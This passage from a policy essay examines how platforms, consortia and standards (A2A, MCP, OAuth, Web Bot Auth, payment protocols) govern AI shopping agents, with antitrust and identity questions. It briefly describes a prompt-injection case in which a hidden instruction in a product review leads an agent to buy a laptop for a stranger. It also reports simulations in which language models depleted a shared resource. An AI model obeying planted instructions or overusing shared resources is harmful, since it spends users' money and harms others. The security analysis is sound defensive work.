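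According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. If that includes ChatGPT Agent, Amazon can't be blocking agents only because they fail to identify themselves. It might still worry about passwords or want a contract first, but it would need to state and defend that reason.

### Agents that control a phone

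A similar dispute broke out in China in December 2025, when ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao agent on a phone made by ZTE. The agent could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out. Other apps, including some from Alibaba, also restricted the agent.

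Tencent said that it had taken no special action and that the agent might have set off WeChat's existing security checks. This is plausible, because automated tapping in a payment app looks a lot like fraud. But Tencent and Alibaba also make AI assistants that compete with Doubao. ByteDance withdrew the agent's ability to operate WeChat, and then limited its use in banking apps, payment apps and some games. It made these concessions within about a week, before a court or regulator could examine the apps' reasons.

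The European Union puts more of the burden on the platform. Its Digital Markets Act requires very large platforms, called gatekeepers, to give competitors access to the same operating system features their own services use. In January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must do this for rival AI services on Android, so that those services could use the features as effectively as Google's Gemini can. The Commission planned to finish within six months. Google objected that further rules could compromise privacy and security.

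To address that concern, the act lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system, but the measures have to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper has to justify them. Under a rule like this, ByteDance would not have had to prove that its agent was harmless before getting access to the phone. However, access to Android doesn't guarantee access to the apps on it. A rival agent might get every feature that Gemini has and still be blocked by a shopping or banking app.

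### Agents loyal to their users

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make a broader case for giving users control. They worry that the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce, or the firms trying to replace them, will also control people's agents. Such "platform agents" could watch users more closely, make it harder for them to leave the platform and steer their choices towards the company's interests. They instead want "agent advocates" that users control and that protect users' choices.

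This would take more than a right to enter other people's websites. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar call for public access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. The proposal doesn't favour Perplexity over Amazon. Perplexity could also use Comet to collect data or steer purchases, so an agent from a small company can still be a platform agent.

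The best security objection is that a loyal agent can be hijacked. Suppose an agent reads a product review with a hidden instruction to send a $900 laptop to a stranger, and follows it. The agent has its user's password and card, so the order looks as if it came from her. When she disputes the charge, the seller or the marketplace may lose the money. The harm an attacker can do grows with what the agent is able to do for its user. A marketplace that had to admit every user's agent would take on the risk of each agent maker's mistakes.

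I think this is right about the risk, but it doesn't show that the marketplace should choose which companies' agents to admit. The marketplace's own agent reads the same reviews and can fall for the same trick. A marketplace can reduce the risk for every agent by asking the shopper to confirm a large order or a new delivery address on a separate device. It does have one advantage with its own agent, because it can test and repair it. For outside agents it needs a substitute, such as test results or a promise by the agent's maker to cover losses.

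### When companies agree on a guardrail

If one company can't be trusted to write a rule that binds its competitors, the companies could write it together. But a joint safety rule is an agreement among competitors, and antitrust law forbids such agreements when they unreasonably restrain trade.

The US Supreme Court dealt with an older version of this problem in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). A private fire safety association was due to vote on whether to approve plastic pipes for wiring in its electrical code. Makers of steel pipes, who said plastic was a fire hazard, recruited people to join the association and vote against approval. They won the vote, but the court held that they could be liable under antitrust law. It also accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition when fair procedures stop interested members from biasing the result. So a group of AI companies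 could probably defend a shared guardrail more easily if rivals and customers had a fair say in it.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. They will probably need more evidence, because similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement. Although the suit is about the pace of development and not how agents treat each other, a company's lawyers may still see it as a reason to avoid joint safety work altogether.

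Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, then asked antitrust experts about the idea in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

There are good reasons to prefer guidance to an exemption. Companies could use an exemption to hide agreements that have little to do with safety, and the steel pipe makers would surely have asked for one. Guidance leaves the courts free to look at what the companies did. But it protects companies less, because even if regulators say what they won't prosecute, customers can still sue, as the subscribers did in September.

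The effect on competition also depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing the text of a new prompt injection, so that everyone can defend against it, does little to reduce competition. An agreement that no company's agent will shop on a rival's site without permission would reduce it a lot, even if every company sincerely thought the rule was safer. An agreement to reject any agent that fails a common test falls in between. It could keep out dangerous agents, but if the companies that wrote the test all pass easily and newcomers can't afford to take it, the agreement starts to look like a boycott.

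### Telling a safety rule from an exclusionary one

Motives are hard to prove, and a company can have two at once, so it's more useful to ask whether a rule works the way a safety rule should. Five tests seem reasonable, whether one platform or a group wrote the rule.

The platform should publish its criteria, so that an agent maker knows what to fix. Amazon's terms partly do this, because they require agents to identify themselves. But in the letter, Kaba also demands that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon decides about agents in its store, and gives no standard that an agent could meet to be allowed in. A platform can publish its requirements but keep its methods for detecting cheaters secret, since revealing them would help attackers.

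Amazon should also apply the rule to its own agents. It says that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, so Buy for Me should identify itself to other retailers and stay away from those that decline. Exceptions can be fair, since Amazon knows more about the security of its own software than about Meta's. If Amazon makes one for that reason, it could let an outside auditor test both.

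The third test is evidence of harm. Amazon had some, because security researchers had published weaknesses in Comet. One of the audits Kaba cited came from Brave, which makes a competing browser, though that doesn't make its findings false. The evidence was about what attackers could do, and Kaba's letter didn't identify any Amazon customer who had lost money through Comet. A platform shouldn't have to wait for a theft to act, but a permanent ban needs better evidence than a pause of a few days.

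The platform should then look for a less restrictive way to prevent the same harm. If it can't tell who runs an agent, signed identification would fix that without a ban. If it fears fraudulent orders, it could let agents search and fill a basket but ask the shopper to approve the payment. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have identified its agent. This counts against Perplexity because it made the less restrictive options harder to use. Amazon would need to show that it would admit an agent that did identify itself.

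Finally, developers of blocked agents should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the platform. Perplexity can argue its case in court, but the trial is due almost two years after Amazon sued. A start-up with less money might have closed by then, and ByteDance gave up its WeChat feature within days. A faster procedure could let a platform block an agent at once if it suspects an attack, but require the platform to give its reasons to an outside reviewer within about a week and readmit the agent if it can't support them.

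A platform could still pass most of these tests and exclude its rivals. It could publish a demanding security standard that matches how it built its own agent, apply it to everyone and cite real attacks as evidence. Asking about less restrictive alternatives is the most likely way to expose this, but answering that question takes technical knowledge that few judges have and that the platform has a strong incentive to withhold.

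## Shared governance: who takes part, who pays and who is left out

When a platform writes a rule for other companies' agents, people will suspect it of protecting its own business. If the companies that have to follow the rule write it together, that suspicion weakens but doesn't disappear. Somebody also has to pay for the work, the companies have to agree, and many people whom the rule affects will have no say in it.

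### What makes governance shared

The rules of a federated scheme bind every member, even those that disagree with them. Reid and colleagues note that members may share a goal or compete. In 2025, the payments network Swift ran a trial in which 13 banks shared patterns of fraud without sharing customer data. The banks all wanted to catch fraudsters, whereas sellers on a marketplace compete for customers and may have had no part in writing the terms that bind them.

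Unlike a federated scheme, polycentric governance has no common rulebook, because its authorities are independent. An agent shopping online may be subject to a marketplace's terms, a card network's rules, its developer's usage policy and two countries' consumer laws. Some of these authorities may run federated schemes themselves. A federated scheme can suspend a rule-breaker from the whole shared environment, while a company expelled by one authority in a polycentric system may be able to keep operating under another.

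People often confuse both arrangements with things that are merely open:

- An open-source licence lets anyone read, copy and change a program. One company may still decide what goes into the official version, and anyone who dislikes a guardrail can delete it from their own copy.
- An open protocol is a format that anyone may use. An agent can follow the format perfectly and send lies in it.
- Consultation lets people comment on a rule that someone else will decide.

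Fernihough doesn't distinguish between some of these. He wants "transparent, open-source governance" on the model of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses Linux and many other software projects. He is right that outsiders can audit open code, which is an advantage over a proprietary guardrail. But he doesn't explain who would vote on the rules, or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

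### Police departments and irrigation canals

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren brought the word "polycentric" into this debate in 1961, when they used it to describe American metropolitan areas with many overlapping local authorities that reformers wanted to merge. They argued that independent authorities can work as a system if they take account of one another, make contracts and have somewhere to settle conflicts. Whether they do so has to be checked case by case.

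In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, and her colleagues compared police departments in several American cities. They found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods across the measures they used. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when many departments did the ordinary police work and only a few bodies ran radio communications and crime laboratories. With a similar split for AI agents, each marketplace might judge its own sellers while all the marketplaces share one identity register.

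Ostrom is best known for her work on shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. She found many groups that had kept these going for a long time under their own rules, although many economists expected users to ruin them unless a government or a private owner took charge. In Nepal, farmers who ran their own irrigation systems generally grew more rice and shared water more fairly than farmers on government-run systems.

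The rules varied too much from place to place to copy, so she looked for conditions that the lasting systems had in common. A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two-thirds supported her list. Six of the conditions bear on agents:

- Clear boundaries: everyone can tell who is a legitimate user. An agent that can drop a bad name and return under a new one defeats this.
- A say in the rules: most of the people affected can help to change them.
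- Accountable monitors: those who watch for offences are users or answer to them.
- Graduated penalties: they start small and grow with repeated offences, like the warnings, fines and suspensions in the pricing experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.
- Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Nesting: small groups handle local matters, and larger bodies handle what spills over.

Agents do overuse shared resources, which is the problem these conditions address. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a similar resource. With neutral instructions, the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

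Farmers who share a canal know their neighbours and expect to deal with them for years. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, anonymous people who couldn't talk overused the shared resource. When they could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines, they reached about 90% of the best possible result. A marketplace with a few hundred established sellers is a bit like the canal, but the open web is much more like the experiments where anonymous people couldn't talk, so Ostrom's findings support self-government less strongly there.

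### An agreement and the software that applies it

In the scheme that Reid and colleagues describe, the agreement layer binds organisations and the infrastructure layer handles their agents' messages and actions.

An agreement starts by fixing one meaning for terms such as "deadline", "place order" and "authorise payment". Otherwise, one company may read "deadline" as the day the goods leave and another as the day they arrive. Each company's agent acts correctly on its own reading, so nobody notices the mistake until the goods are late. The agreement can also require members to test their agents together, since no company can accurately simulate an agent whose design it can't see. And it can settle in advance who hears disputes and who bears which losses.

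The infrastructure enforces the rules that software can check. It can reject badly formed messages, verify identities and delay payments. It can also combine the companies' logs into one record, with each company signing its own part. A company can't later deny having given the account it signed, though the signature doesn't prove that the logged actions happened.

In the earlier server purchase example, the buyer lowered its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through the negotiation, and the agent never noticed. The marketplace's agreement could say that an order is "authorised" only if the buyer's own system has confirmed the spending limit within the past five minutes. The marketplace's software would then reject any acceptance with an older confirmation. After days of haggling, the agent would have to check again, learn that the limit was now $10,000, and be unable to close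 the deal. The members might have found the flaw earlier, in a joint test where somebody lowered a limit halfway through a negotiation.

Neither layer would do this well alone. With only the agreement, the agent could still have relied on the old limit, and the supplier would have learned of the breach when the buyer refused to pay. With only the software, the buyer might have entered the time its agent last read its instructions instead of the time the company last confirmed the limit, and the message would have passed the check with the wrong time in it.

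The buyer's system could also send a new confirmation without checking the limit. The marketplace can't detect this, so the agreement has to specify who pays. Making the buyer pay seems fair, because only the buyer can fix its system. The supplier may also lose another sale if it sets servers aside for a two-day cooling-off period and the buyer cancels. Software can enforce a cancellation fee, but the members have to decide the amount.

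### What sharing gains, and at what price

The clearest benefit of sharing information is that members can detect abuse that spans platforms. A fraud ring that moves from bank to bank leaves a small trace at each, and only banks that pool what they know will see the pattern. But the people who most need restraint, such as those who build agents to cheat strangers, have the least reason to join. Members can treat non-members more carefully, for example by asking for payment in advance. This also hurts honest non-members, such as a small shop that can't afford the joint tests and so looks the same to members as a fraudster.

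Shared governance also limits self-interest. If agent makers and retailers had votes on Amazon's identification rule, Amazon would find it harder to write a version that only its own agent could meet. Large companies can still capture a shared body because they can spare the engineers who write the drafts and attend every meeting. Adding members doesn't help much if they all want the same thing, so a marketplace and an agent maker with opposite interests will probably watch each other better than 50 marketplaces would.

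Local knowledge also matters because a freight exchange can recognize fake bookings that a general standards committee would probably miss. But when members with different businesses have to agree on one rule, they may settle for the weakest one proposed. Suppose one marketplace rejects any cooling-off period, another would accept up to two hours and a third up to 24. If each has a veto, there will be no cooling-off period. A majority vote could produce a two-hour period, as long as the marketplace that wanted none doesn't leave. A better arrangement might set a low common minimum and let each marketplace add to it.

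Committees are also slow, while a new prompt injection can spread within hours. Members could let a small security team block an attack immediately, then vote within, say, a week on whether to keep the block.

Finally, shared governance can give a voice to the people who bear the burden, which is fairer and can also make rules work better. In a field experiment in Colombia, villagers decided how much to take from a simulated forest. Some could discuss the problem face to face, with no rule in force. Others had an official limit, with a one-in-16 chance of inspection each round, and they took more than those who could talk. Companies may behave differently from villagers, and better inspection might have changed the result. But the experiment suggests that a rarely enforced rule imposed from outside can work less well than letting people discuss the problem themselves.

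Shared governance has to include the right groups. A council of only sellers could vote for higher prices and satisfy every member. Including more groups may make it less clear who is responsible for what. The agreement can limit this problem by making one party responsible for each step. In the server purchase, the buyer could be responsible for the limit, the marketplace for the delay and the arbitrator for a timely decision. But it's much harder to hold anyone responsible for voting for a bad rule.

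### Ten platforms and one guardrail

Why would a company not adopt a guardrail that benefits everyone? The numbers in this illustration are invented. Ten platforms can each adopt a guardrail at a cost of 4. Each adoption averts harm worth 1 to every platform, including the one that adopts. Let k be the number of the other nine platforms that have adopted. One platform's payoff is then:

- If it adopts: (k + 1) − 4 = k − 3
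- If it doesn't: k

A platform that adopts, even out of goodwill, helps its rivals but leaves itself 3 worse off whatever the others do. So no platform adopts and each gets 0, although each would get 10 − 4 = 6 if all ten adopted. Reid and colleagues expect the same of agents that share a limited resource, where an organisation that holds back soon loses out to those that don't.

Now suppose that trade with each other platform is worth 1, and that adopters refuse to trade with non-adopters. An adopter trades with the k other adopters, while a non-adopter trades with the 9 − k others that haven't adopted. The payoffs become:

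- If it adopts: k + (k + 1) − 4 = 2k − 3
- If it doesn't: (9 − k) + k = 9

| Other platforms that have adopted | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 |

A platform gains by adopting only if 2k − 3 > 9, or k > 6, which means at least seven of the other nine have already adopted. Universal adoption and no adoption are both stable, even though each platform gets 15 if all adopt and 9 if none do.

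A voluntary scheme therefore can't start with companies joining one at a time, because the first few would lose money. They could instead sign a pledge that takes effect only once eight have signed. Each of the eight would then have seven partners and get 11 instead of 9, and the remaining two would gain by joining. A sponsor could also pay part of the cost. But as long as adopters refuse to deal with non-adopters, a subsidy of 3 only lowers the number of earlier adopters needed to make joining worthwhile from seven to five, because an early adopter still loses most of its trade.

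Refusing to trade with platforms that lack a guardrail can also keep a bad rule in place. Suppose the guardrail costs 4 and averts no harm. Once all ten platforms have adopted it, each gets 9 − 4 = 5. A platform that dropped it alone would lose all its trade and get 0, so they all keep paying for a useless guardrail. Members therefore need a way to repeal a rule together. Antitrust law is another reason for them to be careful about agreeing not to trade with outsiders.

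Real platforms differ in size, which changes the result a lot. If one platform accounts for most of the trade, its decision alone may be enough to bring in the rest. It could then write the rule by itself, without the check on self-interest that shared governance was supposed to provide.

### Who votes in the industry's foundations

The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 as a neutral home for agent software. It began with Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and one project each from Block and OpenAI. The founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2025). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents find one another and hand over tasks, joined in August 2026.

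The terms in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, published in spring 2026, tie influence closely to money. The dues below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Dues | Formal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A board seat each, with all eight places taken |
| Gold | $200,000 | One board seat shared by all Gold members, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Working groups and nominations to committees |
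| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | No vote |

The Platinum members can therefore decide almost anything they agree on. No Platinum places are left, so other companies can't buy the same influence. The technical committee also has one representative from each Platinum member, according to Nalley (2026) in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals.

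Smaller members can contribute through the foundation's seven working groups, which cover subjects such as identity, security and agentic commerce and are open to every level of membership. The groups make proposals for the board and the technical committee, so a Silver member can help draft a proposal without having a vote on it. This gives smaller members more influence than consultation usually does, but it falls short of shared power. The technical committee also records its meetings and lets anyone watch, which makes it easier to notice if a large company is getting its way too often.

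The Agentic AI Foundation grew from 146 members in February to 305 in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Visa, Wells Fargo and Alibaba joined as Gold members in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the browser maker Mozilla joined in the autumn as non-voting Associates. A public agency may prefer not to vote on an industry body's decisions. But the foundation reserves no seats for shoppers, people who run agents at home, or the volunteers who maintain the software that agents use.

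A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes this arrangement as neutral governance that protects the protocol from "single-vendor constraints". That's fair in that no one vendor controls the board, but the neutrality is between large vendors and does not extend to everybody else. Nalley, who chairs the board, works for Amazon Web Services. If the foundation wrote a rule on when a shop may turn away an agent, Amazon, its parent company, would have a direct interest in what the rule said.

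So far, the foundation mostly maintains software and message formats. By October it had ten projects, and the newest included tools for training agents and for running their tasks in isolation, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). Some of this work affects safety. Nalley explains that MCP lets programs connect without registering first, which attackers can exploit to trick users into granting access. The maintainers are working on better identification and on tests of whether software follows the protocol.

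Rules like these can settle what a program must prove before it connects, but not what its agent may do afterwards, such as how much it can spend or whether it can mislead a buyer. The membership terms set out fees and committee seats but no penalty for a company whose agents cheat. AGNTCY, the group that Fernihough's employer helped to found, is also a Linux Foundation project, and its work on shared standards leaves the same gap. The foundation could become a rule-setter, since its working groups already cover risk and commerce. It would then need to give people outside the industry a vote and find someone able to enforce the rules.

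### How browsers discipline certificate authorities

Competing companies already enforce shared security rules on the web. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which a certificate authority signs after checking that the applicant controls the site. Each browser maker keeps a list of authorities it trusts. If a site's certificate comes from anyone else, the browser warns the user not to continue.

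Losing a place on those lists can destroy an authority. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists within days of the discovery, and it was bankrupt within a month. In 2017, Google accused Symantec, one of the largest authorities, of poorly supervising how certificates were issued. Cutting Symantec off overnight would have broken a great many websites, so browsers withdrew trust in stages, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

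Browser makers and certificate authorities negotiate common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. In 2019, the authorities voted down a proposal to limit new certificates to about 13 months. The next year, Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates with longer terms anyway, and Google and Mozilla followed. They could do this because browser makers control the lists of authorities their browsers trust. This avoided settling for a weak rule that every member would accept, but it made the vote look optional.

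This is quite a good model for agent identity. A marketplace could keep a list of bodies whose agent credentials it accepts, and remove any that vouch carelessly. Reid and colleagues also point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that removed most of the cost of adopting certificates by issuing them free and automatically. In August 2026 they found no equivalent for agents and no single party with the standing or funding to build one. The Linux Foundation has since taken in the Agent Name Service, a project for verifying agents' identities, but it will matter only if the platforms that agents use decide to rely on it.

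The model works less well for an agent's conduct. Anyone can look for a false certificate in the public logs that authorities now use, but a log can't show whether a sales pitch was misleading. Browser makers also didn't depend on selling certificates, so they had little to gain from ruining an authority, but a marketplace that sells its own shopping agent would gain a good deal from removing a rival's.

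### How card networks make merchants pay

Card networks found a way to bind millions of businesses that would never have volunteered. In 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to maintain one security standard for every business that handles card details. The council writes the standard but leaves enforcement to the networks, which have contracts with banks, which in turn have contracts with merchants. After a breach, the network can charge the merchant's bank, and the bank passes the charge on to the merchant. A merchant can avoid the rules only by refusing cards, which few can afford to do.

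The cost falls largely on merchants, who can comment on the standard but don't control it. The largest need an outside assessment every year, while smaller ones can usually fill in a questionnaire instead. After criminals broke into the systems of the American retailer Genesco, Visa collected about $13 million from the retailer's banks, which recovered the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that it hadn't broken the rules. Visa had decided that a penalty was due, set the amount and collected it, so Genesco had to go to court for an independent judgment.

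Passing the assessment didn't guarantee security either. Target, a much larger American retailer, was certified as compliant in September 2013, and within three months thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from it. Agents change faster than shop tills, so an annual certificate would probably be even less reliable for them.

The networks had more success with a rule about who bore fraud losses. From October 2015, losses from counterfeit cards used in American shops generally fell on whichever side hadn't adopted chip technology, the shop or the bank that issued the card. Shops without chip readers could keep taking cards, but they risked having to cover the fraud. Petrol stations, where replacing the pumps was expensive, got extensions until 2021.

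A rule of this kind would change the illustration with ten platforms. Suppose adopters trade with everyone, but a non-adopter has to pay x to each adopter it deals with, to cover the extra risk. The payoffs are then:

- If it adopts: 9 + (k + 1) − 4 + x(9 − k)
- If it doesn't: 9 + k − xk

The difference is 9x − 3, which doesn't depend on k. If x is more than a third, the first platform to adopt the guardrail gains as much as the last, so no platform has to wait for seven others. Honest outsiders can also keep trading while they save up for the guardrail.

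This works only if a contract or law already requires non-adopters to pay. Card networks have such contracts with the banks on both sides of a sale. They could put the loss from a mistaken agent purchase on whichever side failed to keep a signed record of what the cardholder had allowed. But an agent that plants a malicious instruction on a forum, or offers bad code to a volunteer's software project, may never use a card, and its owner has usually not signed any contract that would make them pay.

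## Interoperability standards and what they can enforce

Even agents whose owners have signed no contract follow published formats, because other software couldn't process their messages otherwise. This makes the formats an appealing place to put safety rules.

Interoperable agents from different makers can deal with one another, but they are safe only if they do so within rules that protect the people affected. Email has been interoperable for more than 40 years without being safe in this sense. Its basic standard carries a fraudulent message as readily as an honest one, so mail companies had to build their spam filters separately.

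### Shared systems outside the agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe what else would have to surround agents to make their dealings safe. By "agent infrastructure" they mean shared technical systems and protocols, outside any one agent, that affect how agents deal with the world. They give it three functions:

- Attribution connects an action to an agent, its user or someone else. An agent could carry an identifier, for example, or a certificate that it had passed a test.
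- Interaction systems shape how agents deal with others. A website could give agents their own channel, which it could close during an attack without shutting out human visitors.
- Response means detecting harm and repairing it, for instance through incident reports or a way to undo what an agent did.

Better training can't replace this infrastructure, because a shop that receives an order still needs to know who will pay if the order is wrong. The functions also depend on one another. A shop that can't trace a bad order to anyone, for example, has nobody to complain to.

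### One purchase, from search to receipt

Suppose a shopper asks her agent to buy waterproof hiking boots for up to $150, and the agent finds a shop with a sales agent. The table shows the main standard for each step. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which appears twice, writes many of the internet's technical standards.

| Step | Main standard | Who is behind it | What it checks | What it leaves open |
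|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A2A agent card | Agentic AI Foundation | The card's format and, if the shop signs it, its source | Whether the shop is honest |
| Identification | Web Bot Auth | IETF | Who holds the key that signed a request | What the agent will do next |
| Delegated authority | OAuth | IETF | Whether the agent has a valid permission | Whether it uses the permission as its owner intended |
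| Messages | A2A between agents, MCP between an agent and its tools | Agentic AI Foundation | The structure of each message | Whether the content is true |
| Payment | Trusted Agent Protocol, Agent Pay, AP2 | Visa, Mastercard, Google | The agent, the card or the shopper's consent | Whether the goods match their description |
| Record | Signed payment records, with no general standard | Payment companies | Who signed what | Anything nobody signed |

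The shop publishes its agent card, a small file at a standard address on its website. The card lists what the sales agent can do, where to send messages and how to log in. The shopper's agent can read the card only if it already has the shop's address or finds it in a directory, and whoever runs the directory decides which shops appear.

When the shopper's agent visits, the shop can use Web Bot Auth to check where the request came from. The company that operates the agent keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key on its website. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and the shop checks the signature with the public key. A forger can't pretend to be OpenAI without stealing OpenAI's key, but can still register a new web address, publish a key there and sign every request correctly.

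If the shopper has an account with the shop, the agent also needs permission to use it. Under OAuth, the agent sends her to the shop's login page, where she logs in and approves what the agent may do, so it never sees her password. The shop then gives the agent a token, a digital pass with limited permissions and usually an expiry date. Ordinary OAuth permissions can be as broad as "place orders", but with an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, they can specify an amount and a purpose.

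The two agents then discuss boots through A2A, which also tracks whether a task is under way, waiting for an answer or finished. The shopper's agent might use MCP to look up her shoe size in a file. According to MCP's specification, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so developers have to build consent and access controls around it. They should also treat a tool's description as untrusted unless it comes from a server they trust.

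The payment schemes check different things. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. It lets a shop check that a Visa-approved agent signed the request, and whether the agent came to browse or to pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for a particular registered agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals mainly with the shopper's consent. She signs the exact basket and price if she is present, or signs her conditions in advance and lets the agent complete a purchase that meets them.

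Suppose the boots arrive and leak. The card was genuine, the signatures were valid, the messages had the right structure and the price was $140. Software can confirm that $140 is less than $150, but none of these standards can verify that the boots are waterproof. The shopper's agent had only the sales agent's statement that they were.

The standards still let her show which shop made the sale and what she asked for. If the signed basket included the word "waterproof", the shop can't easily deny having promised it. If the promise came up only in conversation, she depends on the two sides' logs. No general standard covers such logs yet, though the IETF held an exploratory session on tracing what agents do under delegated authority at its November 2026 meeting.

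### What counts as an agent's identity

Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant who attended that meeting, points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that OAuth's users have often failed to distinguish between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Agents make this more confusing because an agent can start a subagent to do part of its job.

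Which identity matters depends on the problem. To fix a bug that makes an agent order two pairs of boots, a shop needs to know which software placed the order. To stop a copy that an attacker has taken over, it needs to know which copy. To get paid, it needs to identify a person or company. Flanagan adds that a service may not need to identify the agent at all. A shop that sells a $15 pair of socks and takes payment in advance could rely on proof of payment.

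People often bypass these standards by giving the agent their password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this has quickly become common. The shop then can't tell the agent from the shopper, and its log records the order as hers even if she never saw it. An agent running under her user account on her laptop creates the same confusion.

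South and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that agents should act visibly on someone's behalf instead of impersonating that person. They wrote their white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. They find that existing standards work fairly well when a company's agents use its own systems, but have serious gaps when agents work across companies or pass tasks to other agents. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) later told NIST that the identity systems beneath agents were still maturing, and that people expected more detailed results than organisations' existing systems provided.

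### Who would vouch for an agent

A signature is only as useful as the shop's reasons to trust whoever vouches for the key. No issuer of agent identities has the broad acceptance that passport offices have for people. The obvious candidates each know only part of what a shop might want to know:

- A model developer knows its model, but may know nothing about the person using it.
- A bank knows its customer, but not what software she has installed.
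- A company register knows that a firm exists, but not which agents it runs.

Several organisations are trying to fill the gap. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, reports on work by GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords. FIDO is looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST describes this work as at an early phase. The US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing agents' identity, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

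The shop may not need a single issuer that knows everything. A bank could sign a statement that the shopper can pay, and a developer could sign one about the software. The shop would have to decide which statements it needed for a given sale and would still have to trust each issuer to vouch carefully.

### When a new identity costs nothing

Moltbook, the social network for agents, had no way to tell whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Anyone could also register agents in bulk with a simple script. In early 2026, the cloud security company Wiz found Moltbook's database exposed on the internet. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners for the site's roughly 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 agents each.

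These figures show that the number of agents was a poor guide to the number of independent participants. If 88 agents praise a shop, they may all belong to the shop's owner. The figures don't prove that nearly all the accounts were fake, since one person can legitimately run several agents. But a standard that checked only whether each account had a valid key would have accepted all 1.5 million.

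The database also exposed the accounts' keys, which would have let a stranger take over almost any agent on the site. These were bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. NIST recommends tokens that an agent can use only if it also proves that it holds a separate private key, so a thief who copied just the token couldn't use it.

Cheap identities also weaken penalties. Suppose a dishonest sales agent makes $300 before a marketplace expels it, and its owner can register another for $5. The owner gains $295 each time and has no reason to stop. If the marketplace also required a $400 deposit and kept it after expelling a cheat, the owner would lose $105 each time. An honest seller would get the deposit back, but would need $400 to start.

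Friedman and Resnick studied this problem before AI agents existed, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). When anyone can cheat and come back under a new name, established members have good reason to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones.

### Taking permission back

An owner may need to cancel her agent's permission because an attacker has hijacked the agent or because she has changed her mind. Every shop that might accept the permission then needs to know that she has cancelled it.

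Many shops' systems check tokens without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but a cancelled token keeps working until it expires. If the owner cancels at a random moment, the agent keeps its access for half the token's lifetime on average, and for the full lifetime at most. With one-hour tokens, the average is 30 minutes, long enough for an agent to place thousands of orders. Five-minute tokens cut the average to two and a half minutes, but the agent has to renew them 12 times as often, and if the issuer's server fails, every agent that depends on it loses access within five minutes.

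The shop could instead ask the issuer before each order. A cancellation would then take effect almost immediately, but the issuer would learn where and when the shopper shops. Issuers could also send a warning when something changes, and the OpenID Foundation has standards for this, but it works only for shops that have arranged to receive the warnings.

In the server purchase, the agent's first renewal after the buyer lowered the limit could have given it the new one.

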